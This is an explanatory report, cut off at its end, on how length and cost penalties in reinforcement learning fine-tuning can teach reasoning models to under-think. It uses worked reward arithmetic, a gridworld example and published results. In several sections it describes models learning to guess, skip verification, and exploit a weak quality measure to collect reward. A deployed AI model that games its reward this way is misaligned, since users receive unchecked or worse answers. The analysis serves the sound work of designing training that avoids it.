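# Cost and length penalties in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and how they can teach models to under-think

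## Background: training by reward and the cost of thinking

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in building a model. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. This working takes time and money, so developers often add a *cost term* to the score, which lowers it as an attempt uses more tokens, tool calls, seconds or dollars. The most common kind is the length penalty.

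A cost term is meant to reduce wasted effort, but it also rewards guessing, skipped checks and other shortcuts whenever they lower the penalty by more than they lower the task reward. A model trained with one can therefore learn to think too little. Most of the controlled evidence on when this happens comes from open models of about 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

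### The training loop

RL fine-tuning is most straightforward on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or code that must pass tests. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek used simple rules to reward R1-Zero, the RL-only forerunner of its R1 model, for correct answers and for putting its working and answer between the right tags.

In one round of training, the model attempts a prompt several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning and any tool calls, is a *rollout*. The checker gives every rollout a *task reward*, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than some baseline. The update then makes the tokens of rollouts with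 a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Algorithms differ in the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024 and which DeepSeek used for R1, compares a rollout only with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts one problem four times.

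| Rollout | Tokens used | Answer | Task reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | 2,400 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | 200 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3,100 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the last column. If only A had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A's advantage would then be +1.73 and each of the others' −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group.

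The calculation doesn't use the token column, so A and B get the same advantage although B took four times as long. GRPO also gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless re-check in the middle of B becomes more likely along with the step that found the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to fix this limitation.

Real runs repeat the loop on a large scale. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million rollouts.

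### Why reasoning gets long

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes between the question and its final answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on harder problems it needs to write out intermediate results that later tokens can build on. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that, without a chain of thought, today's frontier models succeed half the time on problems that take a person a little over three minutes.

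R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, learned to write long chains of thought without any reward for length. Its average response grew steadily during training, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It suddenly began to use the word "wait" often as it went back over earlier steps. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, length and accuracy both jumped, so at least some of the extra text was improving its answers.

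*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a correctness-only reward must also produce text that does nothing to solve the problem. In its simplified model, a problem needs K successful steps. At each moment the policy can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability p, write filler, or stop and answer. The paper concludes that no policy with a finite average stopping time is optimal, but this is too strong. A policy that could recognise its K-th success would stop there, after K/p attempts on average, and would always be right, so the theorem holds only if the policy cannot tell when it has finished. The proof also leaves out the possibility that further steps do harm. Still, when only correctness is rewarded, stopping sooner never increases the reward, and a model unsure of its answer has an incentive to continue, which is enough to explain the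 interest in cost terms.

### What the tokens cost, and how many are wasted

A model generates each token only after the one before it, so delay grows with length. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, includes an example from March 2025 in which DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds to work out whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger.

Providers such as OpenAI bill reasoning tokens as output, so longer chains of thought cost more. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found that the chain of thought made up a median 94.7% of the cost of answering across the reasoning runs they examined, at late May 2026 prices. They work for Lenovo, which sells the on-premises hardware their paper favours, but this figure rests mainly on published token counts and list prices. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the models in the study, cost $3.60 per million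 tokens in the cloud. At that price, a 10,000-token chain costs 3.6 cents for one question and $36,000 for a million questions.

Using more tokens to reason often improves accuracy. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rises from 67.1% to 76.3% when the user raises its effort setting from 25 to 100, which uses about 2.5 times as many tokens. But longer reasoning isn't always more accurate. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called OckBench, 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with similar accuracy differ by a factor of 3.3 in tokens and 5 in delay.

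Thinking models can waste tokens on simple questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on a set of simple queries, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Most of the thinking models wrote more than 1,300 tokens of reasoning per query. Qwen3-8B, which can run with thinking on or off, averaged 1,588 tokens and got 98.1% right with thinking on, compared with 95.9% with it off. On the benchmark's hard problems, turning thinking on raised the model's accuracy from 14.0% to 47.7%.

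It is harder to say how much of a typical chain is dispensable. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five reasoning models and found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. Zhai and colleagues cut correct maths rollouts short and forced an answer. Across four models of 7 to 671 billion parameters, 61–93% of the steps were dispensable. The share fell to 31–60% when a separate model had to answer from the same shortened text, so the higher figures are partly due to problems the original models could already answer with almost no working.

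All these figures are calculated in hindsight, using the correct answer, which the model doesn't have while it is working on a problem. Zhai and colleagues count only rollouts that ended correctly. If checking rescues one rollout in ten, it will look redundant in the other nine. An estimate that half of all reasoning is redundant therefore doesn't justify training a model to reason half as much.

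### Overthinking and under-thinking

*Overthinking* is using reasoning that does not raise the chance of success. *Under-thinking* is leaving out reasoning or tool use that would raise the chance of success enough to justify the extra time or money for the user. The second definition refers to the user because more thought nearly always takes some time or money, and a gain of one percentage point may be worth a minute's delay when checking a bridge design but not when choosing a film.

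By this definition, a short answer is not necessarily a case of under-thinking, and neither is a wrong answer that no practical amount of thinking would have corrected. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted maths questions by how often Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters solved them. On the easiest and hardest questions, accuracy varied little with length. On questions the models solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct rollouts and lower for shorter and longer ones. These correlations come from models that had no further training, so they do not show what happens when training pushes length down, but they suggest looking for damage on the questions of intermediate difficulty.

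The literature also uses "underthinking" in a different sense. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, apply it to models that leave a promising line of thought too early and switch to another. In their leading example, QwQ-32B-Preview started with an approach that would have solved the problem, dropped it after 411 tokens, went through 24 more ideas and finished with a guess at token 7,681. Such rollouts are long. On the 2024 AIME, the reasoning models studied used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones. Hard problems probably explain some of that gap, since they lead to both longer answers and more errors. But Wang and colleagues also raised accuracy, without retraining, by making the words that signal a change of approach less likely.

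Aggarwal and colleagues use "under-thinking" mainly to mean too little reasoning overall, and this report uses it that way from here on. Under-thinking in Wang's sense can occur in the opposite situation, when a model uses 7,000 tokens jumping between ideas, and a length penalty might even help such a model.

### Putting a cost in the reward

Adding terms to the task reward in order to steer behaviour is called *reward shaping*. DeepSeek did it when R1-Zero mixed languages in its working: for R1 the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The working became more readable and performance slipped a little. A cost term is the same kind of intervention, aimed at effort. In its simplest form:

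reward = task reward − λ × cost

The coefficient λ sets how strongly cost counts against success. Take the four rollouts above and charge 0.1 of reward per thousand tokens. A now scores 0.94 and B 0.76, so training favours the shorter of two correct solutions, as intended. But C scores −0.02 and D −0.31. The 200-token wrong guess now ranks above the wrong answer that followed a long attempt, though neither is any use to anyone. (GRPO then rescales these differences by the spread of the group, which can make a small penalty act like a large one.)

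Developers began using length penalties to train reasoning models at the start of 2025. Kimi k1.5, which its developers described that January, had one in its RL stage. Other groups published methods in February and March, and by April Sui and colleagues had compared five more designs, tested mostly on mathematics with models of roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They judged that such methods shorten reasoning with almost no loss of ability, but this early judgment was based on benchmarks that score only the final answer.

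### A trained habit is different from a setting

People who use a finished model can also make it think less, and the effects are easy to mistake for effects of training. Many providers offer an effort setting, such as OpenAI's, which runs from none to max. A token cap is a separate control that cuts off the output. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used both on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with effort set to high and the cap at 24,000 tokens. On Claude, the cap covers reasoning and answer together, so if the reasoning uses all the tokens, the model gives no answer.

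A tight token cap can make a capable model look weak. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens turned 197 of 512 items from failures into successes and turned no successes into failures. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost nothing, because the model was already finishing within 1,024 tokens.

Asking for brevity in the prompt is a weaker method. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, report findings that RL-trained reasoning models frequently keep reasoning even when the prompt tells them to skip to the answer, while models fine-tuned on worked examples follow the instruction.

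When a cost term in training makes a model brief, that brevity is encoded in the model's parameters. Raising the cap on output length doesn't change it, because the model already stops well short of the cap. It is also harder to notice than truncation, because the model produces a finished answer that looks like any other, while a capped rollout breaks off mid-sentence.

The boundary is not always clear. L1, one of the early methods in Sui and colleagues' survey, adds an instruction to each training prompt to think for a stated number of tokens, and penalises departures from that number. Users can then set how long the model thinks, but only because RL trained it to follow the instruction, and how well it thinks at each length still depends on the reward used in training.

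## Why a price on thinking makes shortcuts pay

Whether a penalty removes wasted or necessary thinking depends first on which behaviour would earn the highest combined reward if training worked perfectly. A model that under-thinks may be doing what earns the most reward.

### Added rewards that leave the goal alone

Reinforcement learning had a theory of added rewards long before it had language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in every situation, and the best policy is the one that earns the most reward on average. The safe additions pay the following amount for a move from state s to state s′:

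F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the *potential* Φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as a rough estimate of how near the state is to the goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The GRPO calculation described earlier does not discount rewards, so γ = 1.

The case γ = 1 shows why the best policy stays the same. The bonuses along a route are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the last potential minus the first. All routes begin in the same state, and if finishing the task counts as one end state, they also end in the same one. Each route therefore gets the same total bonus, and their ranking doesn't change. An agent that walks in a circle gains nothing, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues trace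 some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses without this property. They also prove the converse, that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

A per-token penalty is not potential-based, although it resembles a potential-based scheme until the model stops. A language model's state is the text so far, so a potential of −λ × length would fall by λ with every token, just as a length penalty does. But all finished attempts lead to the same end state, which has a single potential, so a potential-based scheme would have to cancel the whole accumulated penalty when the model stops. A 10,000-token answer and a 100-token answer would then receive the same total penalty. A length penalty is not cancelled, since that would defeat its purpose, so it changes the goal from success to success minus the penalty.

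This change of goal need not be a mistake. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows that one of the test problems in the 1999 paper subtracts 1 from the reward for every step as part of the task itself. Someone who pays for tokens wants success minus cost, provided the price in the reward matches the price they would accept and the task reward covers everything they care about. If both conditions held and the model found the best policy for every task, it could not under-think in the sense used here.

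A training method can also prevent an added reward from ever overriding the task reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses learned estimates of the future task reward and the future added reward, and adjusts the added reward only where it would change which action is best. Applied to a length penalty, a rule like this would let the model do little more than choose the shorter of two equally successful continuations. It also needs a critic (a second network that estimates future reward), which GRPO lacks.

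### A board on which every step costs

An example in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows how the best policy changes as the penalty for each step grows. In the chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent moves around a board four squares wide and three high. The exit in the top right corner gives a reward of +1, and the exit just below it gives −1. A wall blocks the second square of the middle row. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every square other than the exits gives a small penalty, 0.04 in the book's main version.

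The penalty matters most in the third square of the bottom row. The direct route from there goes up past the −1 exit, where a slip can end the game. The long route goes left, up the far side and along the top. The penalty ranges below come from the book, and the last two columns follow from its rules for movement.

| Charge per step | Best policy from this square | Chance of reaching +1 | Average number of moves |
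|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0221 | long route, taking no risk at all | 100% | 10.3 |
| 0.04 | long route, with a small risk | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 0.085 to 0.43 | direct route past the −1 exit | 86.5% | 3.8 |
| above 1.65 | straight to the −1 exit | 1.1% | 2.5 |

The third edition of the book gives the upper two thresholds as 0.4278 and 1.6284. Solving the equations again gives 0.4526 and 1.6497, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Hahsler's *MDP* applies no step penalty to the final move into an exit, which raises the value of the starting square from 0.705 to 0.745. This removes exactly one step penalty from every route, so the comparisons between routes and the thresholds stay the same.

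The policy at the top of the table also wastes moves. In the square beside the −1 exit, the agent keeps walking into the wall on the opposite side, so that it can leave only by slipping up or down. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, points out that this may take many attempts. From that square, the agent needs 11.3 moves on average to finish, compared with 2.3 if it heads straight up. The nine extra moves remove a 12% risk of ending in the −1 exit. This is overthinking if extra moves really do leave the user worse off.

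The change between these policies is abrupt because the value of any fixed policy is a straight line in the step charge, as the hint in AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7* notes. From the third square, the long route is worth 0.948 − 8.42 × charge. The direct route, with the cautious policy everywhere else, is worth 0.756 − 4.13 × charge. The lines cross at a charge of about 0.045. At 0.044 the agent should take the long route and will succeed 97.4% of the time, and at 0.046 it should take the direct route and will succeed 87.8% of the time. Total reward hardly changes at the crossing, so a developer who tracked only reward would miss the drop of nearly ten percentage points in the success rate.

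A language model has a stronger incentive to quit than this agent does. The agent has to make a few moves to reach the bad exit, and it loses a full point there. A model can stop and answer after any token, usually without a penalty, because a wrong answer usually earns a reward of 0.

### Where to stop thinking

Let p(t) be the chance that the model succeeds if it thinks for t thousand tokens, and let c be the reward lost per thousand tokens. The expected reward is

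p(t) − ct

A little more thinking raises the expected task reward at the rate p′(t), the slope of the success curve, and raises the cost at the rate c. While the slope is greater than c, it pays to continue. If further thinking brings steadily smaller gains, the best stopping point is where

p′(t) = c

Suppose the length penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens. On an easy task with p(t) = 1 − e^(−t), the slope is e^(−t), which falls to 0.05 at t = 3.0, so the model stops after about 3,000 tokens with a 95% chance of success. On a hard task with p(t) = 0.6(1 − e^(−t/10)), the slope starts at only 0.06 and falls to 0.05 at t = 1.8. The model stops after about 1,800 tokens with a 10% chance of success, although 30,000 tokens would have given it 57%. It uses fewer tokens on the hard task because early tokens raise the chance of success less there.

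| Price c | Easy task: tokens | Easy task: success | Hard task: tokens | Hard task: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5,800 | 99.7% | 30,000 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 99% | 17,900 | 50% |
| 0.025 | 3,700 | 97.5% | 8,800 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 95% | 1,800 | 10% |
| 0.06 | 2,800 | 94% | 0 | 0% |

The pattern in the table holds for any success curve of the form a(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where t is the amount of thinking, a is the highest success rate that thinking can reach and τ measures how slowly it gets there. If c is the price per unit of thinking, the success rate at the best stopping point is a − cτ. Here τ is 1 for the easy task and 10 for the hard one, so every extra 0.01 on the price lowers the success rate by one percentage point on the easy task and ten on the hard task. A developer who tests a price only on quick problems will therefore miss most of the loss.

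Whether a 10% success rate on the hard task counts as under-thinking depends on how much the user values a correct answer. A price of 0.05 means a correct answer is worth 20,000 tokens, or 7.2 cents at the $3.60 per million tokens that Wani and colleagues give for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. If the user values the answer at 7.2 cents, the model is right to stop early, because 30,000 tokens would cost more than even a correct answer is worth. If the user values it at a dollar, the matching price is 0.0036, and the model should think for about 28,000 tokens, which gives it a 56% chance of success.

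The calculation so far assumes that the model picks its stopping point in advance. A model that can recognise a correct answer when it finds one does better. Here p(t) is the share of attempts that have found the answer by t. The model stops as soon as it succeeds, or gives up when its rate of success given that it hasn't yet succeeded, p′(t)/(1 − p(t)), falls to c. On the easy task that rate is always 1, far above c, so the model continues until it has the answer and succeeds every time, after an average of 1,000 tokens. On the hard task it gives up at about 4,000 tokens, which doubles its success rate to 20%. Recognising a correct answer often takes some checking, so a penalty that trains the model not to check can also remove its ability to stop at the right moment.

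### When guessing wins outright

The slope rule breaks down on tasks where partial work is worth nothing. Suppose that a model succeeds 10% of the time by guessing and 80% of the time after 8,000 tokens, and that stopping anywhere in between is no better than a guess. A guess earns 0.1. Thinking the task through earns 0.8 − 8c. The two are equal at

c = (0.8 − 0.1)/8 = 0.0875

With a penalty of 0.08 per thousand tokens, full thinking earns 0.16, which is more than guessing earns. Raising the penalty to 0.09 cuts that to 0.08, so guessing becomes the best policy and the success rate drops directly from 80% to 10%. A multiplicative bonus, which gives no reward for a short wrong answer, makes guessing far less attractive in the same example. On tasks like this, the penalty should be compared with the average gain in success per thousand tokens over the whole stretch of thinking. The success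 rate doesn't rise at first, so a rule based only on the initial gain would favor guessing at any penalty.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald ran into this problem around 1990, when they studied how a program with limited time should ration its computing. They defined the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the final choice of action, minus a penalty for the time it takes. To keep the calculation manageable, they estimated this value one step at a time, which undervalues any step that is useful only in combination with later ones. Much of mathematics and programming involves such steps, because a partial solution seldom earns proportionate credit.

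Under their definition, a computation is wasted unless it might change what the program does. The expected value of a check is the probability that it will find and fix an error, multiplied by the reward at stake.

RL fine-tuning compares finished rollouts, so in principle it can reinforce a long stretch of thinking that helps only at the end. But it can compare only the rollouts the model produces, and if nearly all of them are guesses, the 80% route will rarely be among them.

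### Work that earns no credit

So far the checker has rewarded everything the user wants. Most checkers cover less than that. Suppose the model spends t thousand tokens on work that affects its score and u thousand on work that doesn't, such as handling inputs that no test covers, confirming that a file was saved, or answering the second half of a two-part question when the checker looks only at the first. The reward is

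p(t) − c(t + u)

Each unit of u lowers the reward by c and adds nothing, so the best u is zero whenever c is above zero. When c is zero, the reward doesn't depend on u, and the model can keep careful habits it learned earlier in training. A smaller c reduces the pressure to drop these habits but doesn't change the best policy. It may still help in practice, because the usual GRPO formula also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which can preserve those habits when c is small.

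*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a system that predicts what an online shopper will search for next. There is no single right prediction, since several phrasings may express the same intent, and past searches partly reflect what the shop had chosen to display. The report warns that combining a length reward with such a weak measure of quality only teaches the model to exploit the measure with less reasoning. The system's designers therefore compare reasoning lengths only among predictions that have passed a quality test, though the length reward can still harm qualities the test doesn't cover.

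A reward based only on final answers gives verification partial credit. If checking corrects one answer in fifty, it raises the reward for that answer, but the length penalty applies to all fifty checks. The other 49 checks may also be valuable to a user, since an answer the model has confirmed is safer to act on than one that happens to be right.

### A habit learned on average

A model learns general tendencies about when to stop thinking from its whole training set, rather than working out the best stopping point for each task separately. A tendency that increases reward in training may be wrong for users' tasks.

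Suppose a check uses 1,000 tokens, carries a penalty of 0.05, and repairs half of all errors. In 95% of the training tasks, the first draft is right 98% of the time, so a check adds one percentage point of success. In the other 5%, the first draft is right only 60% of the time, and a check adds twenty points. A model that always checks gains 0.0195 of task reward per task but loses 0.05 to the penalty. If it stops checking altogether, its reward rises by about 0.03 per task. Learning to recognise doubtful drafts and check only those would add a further 0.0075, about a quarter as much. The model therefore has a much stronger incentive to drop checks than to learn when to make them.

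If most of the users' tasks resemble the harder 5%, each skipped check gives up twenty points of success to save thinking worth five. This can happen even if the length penalty was fair for the training set and the checker was perfectly accurate. Experiments are needed to find out how far such habits carry over in real models. The arithmetic shows only that the reward does little to prevent it, and that the danger is greatest when training tasks are easier than the tasks in use.

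### When a price costs nothing

A penalty can also work as intended. If the success curve climbs more steeply than c up to some point and is flat after that, the best stopping point is where the flat part begins, and the penalty removes every token beyond it without reducing success. If the curve turns downwards because the model abandons correct answers when it reasons for longer, a penalty that cuts the excess raises accuracy.

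He and colleagues found something close to this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on a reward of correctness minus the share of the maximum length used. Under this reward, a correct answer that uses the full allowance scores no better than an instant wrong one. On the MATH benchmark, the trained model wrote less at every level of difficulty. Accuracy dropped slightly on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose a little on most of the hardest. It improved on questions that the original model solved between a quarter and half of the time, where, in the researchers' view, longer answers had often led the model away from a correct line of reasoning. On these questions, the original model was evidently writing past the point where extra length helped. The result comes from one small model on school and competition mathematics. When He and colleagues kept training a 4-billion-parameter model on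 the same reward, its wrong answers grew longer again, which the reward alone does not explain.

The shopping system is a second case. With its full reward, the median length of reasoning was 14 tokens, compared with 62 when the reward covered quality alone. The share of good predictions rose from 73.2% to 78.6%, and outright failures, such as predictions that the software couldn't read, fell from 3.6% to 1.6%, so the system evidently didn't need the longer reasoning. These are the developers' own figures, and the full reward differed from the simpler one in more than its treatment of length, so the shorter reasoning may not be what improved the predictions.

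The outcome depends on the shape of the success curve:

| Success as thinking increases | Best stopping point at price c | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Rises more steeply than c, then stays flat | where the flat part begins | no loss |
| Rises to a peak, then falls | slightly before the peak | a gain over a model that ran well past the peak |
| Rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling | where the slope equals c | a loss that grows with the price and with the slowness of the task |
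| Rises ever more slowly, with a slope below c from the start | immediately | the whole benefit of thinking is lost |
| Stays flat, then jumps after T thousand tokens | at T if the gain divided by T exceeds c, otherwise immediately | no loss, or the whole gain at once |

These curves are specific to a model and a task, and they shift as the model learns. With practice, a hard task may become easy enough that thinking it through would earn more reward than guessing, even under the same penalty that once favored guessing. But a model that has already learned to guess on that task makes few long attempts, so training produces little evidence that longer reasoning now earns more.

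## Choosing the form of the cost term

A designer can make a model less likely to settle into guessing by choosing which rollouts to penalize for length. The penalties in use differ mainly in how they treat wrong answers. They also differ in how they measure length. Some apply a fixed penalty per token, some compare a rollout's length with that of other rollouts for the same prompt, and some compare it with a limit.

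### Four rollouts under eight rewards

The table scores rollouts A to D from the earlier GRPO example. As before, t is the length in thousands of tokens, and "correct" stands for the task reward. The penalty rate is 0.1 per thousand tokens, the budget is 4,000 tokens, the target or limit is 2,000 tokens, and both bonuses use λ = 0.5. The last four rows follow the notation of *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which covers the rewards of Kimi k1.5 and L1, truncation, and the paper's own step bonus.

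| Form | Reward | A: 600 tokens, correct | B: 2,400 tokens, correct | C: 200 tokens, wrong | D: 3,100 tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subtraction | correct − 0.1t | 0.94 | 0.76 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Subtraction from correct rollouts only | 1 − 0.1t if correct, otherwise 0 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative penalty | correct × (1 − 0.1t) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative bonus | correct × (1 + 0.5 × share of budget saved) | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
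| Kimi k1.5 | correct + score for relative length | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0 | −0.50 |
| L1-Exact | correct − 0.1 × distance from target, in thousands | 0.86 | 0.96 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Step bonus | 1.5 if correct within the target, 1 if correct beyond it | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncation | 1 if correct within the limit, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a penalty only from correct rollouts gives the same scores as the multiplicative penalty, because the task reward here is either 1 or 0. The two methods differ when a checker gives partial credit. An answer worth half marks gets no penalty if the designer subtracts only from answers with full marks, but it gets half the full penalty under multiplication. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) prefer multiplication for this reason in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, since reward models trained on human preferences score answers on a continuous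 scale.

The multiplicative bonus is equivalent to a multiplicative penalty. With a budget of T thousand tokens, 1 + λ(1 − t/T) equals (1 + λ)(1 − ct), where c = λ/((1 + λ)T), and the constant factor 1 + λ doesn't affect which policy is best. In the table, c is 0.083. In practice, the bonus form differs by limiting the penalty. However large λ becomes, c stays below 1/T, and a correct answer within the budget always receives a reward of at least 1. LC-R1, one of the methods Li and colleagues compare, uses this form with the longest rollout in the group as the budget.

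### When failures pay too

Flat subtraction is the simplest form and works with any task reward. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts λ × length / maximum length and recommends a small λ, so that the penalty doesn't disturb the task reward much. But even a small λ ranks a short wrong answer above a long wrong one. If all the rollouts for a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and the model learns to give shorter wrong answers to the problems it most needs to work on.

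How much this matters depends on what the model can already do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a toy task in which a model must multiply a row of numbers. A flat length penalty produced an accurate and fast model when applied to a checkpoint from late in pre-training, which already gave some correct answers of medium length. The same penalty made RL fail on an earlier checkpoint.

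The shopping-search predictor described in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* shows the failure on a practical task. A prediction can be short because the shopper's history makes the next search obvious, or because the model guessed a popular search and ignored the history. A long one may be padding, or it may connect purchases from different categories. A global penalty treats the two kinds of short prediction alike, and likewise the two kinds of long one. The developers started every run from the same model and added one change after another to the reward:

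| Reward | Average quality | Outright failures | Outputs with visible reasoning | Median reasoning, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Flat penalty on every rollout | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only on good predictions, above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| The same with a separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
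| The same with λ adjusted during training | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Multiplicative form with rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Partway through the run with the flat penalty, quality was 72.8% with a median of six tokens of reasoning. A developer who stopped there would have reported a tenfold reduction in reasoning with almost no loss of quality. With more training, the reasoning disappeared and quality fell. The predictions still read like real searches, scoring 0.81 for expression compared with 0.76 under the quality-only reward, but their score for being grounded in the shopper's behaviour dropped from 0.76 to 0.39.

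Most of the improvement came from penalizing length only in good predictions, and only for tokens above a budget. The developers introduced these two changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. The last row also combines two changes, multiplication and rank protection. Multiplication alone still lets a worse answer beat a better one when quality is graded. For example, a prediction with quality 0.9 and a 40% length penalty scores 0.54, less than a short, unpenalized one with quality 0.6. Rank protection weakens the length penalty whenever it would reverse a clear difference in quality. If weakening the penalty isn't enough, the reward depends on quality alone.

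### When only successes pay

If wrong answers earn nothing at any length, the expected reward for thinking for t thousand tokens is

p(t)(1 − ct)

and the best stopping point is where

p′(t)(1 − ct) = c × p(t)

Under flat subtraction, the right-hand side was c. Here the penalty applies only if the answer is correct, so an attempt with a 10% chance of success incurs a tenth of the penalty on average. A model that is still likely to fail therefore loses little expected reward by continuing.

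For the hard task used earlier, p(t) = 0.6(1 − e^(−t/10)), a penalty coefficient of 0.05 makes the condition e^(t/10) = 3 − t/10, which gives t = 7.9. The model therefore thinks for about 7,900 tokens and succeeds 33% of the time. Under flat subtraction, it stopped at 1,800 tokens and succeeded 10% of the time.

| Price c | Flat subtraction: tokens | Flat subtraction: success | Multiplicative penalty: tokens | Multiplicative penalty: success |
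|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17,900 | 50% | 21,800 | 53% |
| 0.025 | 8,800 | 35% | 13,100 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 1,800 | 10% | 7,900 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 4,400 | 21% |

On the easy task, p(t) = 1 − e^(−t), the same penalty coefficient of 0.05 gives an optimum of 2,900 tokens and 94% accuracy, almost the same as before. The multiplicative penalty therefore allows more thinking on hard tasks while barely changing the length on easy ones. It still lowers accuracy on the hard task, which the model would solve 60% of the time with unlimited thinking. It also still discourages work that the checker ignores, because a model that is nearly always right incurs almost the full penalty for the extra tokens.

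Users also pay for the tokens of failed attempts, which is an argument for penalizing those attempts too. Flat subtraction matches the user's bill, while the multiplicative penalty understates it. If users would in fact pay 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, thinking for 7,900 tokens on the hard task yields 0.33 and costs 0.40, a net loss, while stopping at 1,800 tokens roughly breaks even. A model penalized only when it succeeds also gets no training signal to abandon a hopeless problem. Gating the penalty on success suits a designer who fears lost ability more than wasted tokens, or who doubts that the price in the reward reflects what users would pay.

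The protection also weakens when guesses succeed. If an instant answer is right with probability p(0), and further thinking brings steadily smaller gains, then answering at once is best whenever

c ≥ p′(0)/p(0)

On a four-option question where the chance of success after t thousand tokens is p(t) = 0.25 + 0.35(1 − e^(−t/10)), guessing immediately becomes the best policy at a penalty of 0.035 per thousand tokens under flat subtraction, and at 0.035/0.25 = 0.14 under gating. Gating raises this threshold by a factor of 1/p(0), which is four here, two for a true-or-false question, and about 1.1 where the model's immediate answer is right 90% of the time. Below the threshold, the model still thinks less than it should. With gating and a penalty of 0.05, it stops after 4,100 tokens with a 37% chance of success, although longer thinking could raise that to nearly 60%. A developer can estimate p(0)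 before training by measuring the starting model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning.

Gating helps less on tasks where partial work is worth nothing. In the earlier example, where only a full 8,000 tokens of thinking beat a guess, the multiplicative penalty raises the penalty rate at which guessing wins only from 0.0875 to 0.109. The bonus does better because its penalty rate has a ceiling. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the rate stays below 0.1 for any λ, so guessing never wins.

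### Length relative to the group

A price per token requires the designer to know roughly how long answers ought to be. Kimi k1.5 avoids this by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Its length score is

0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

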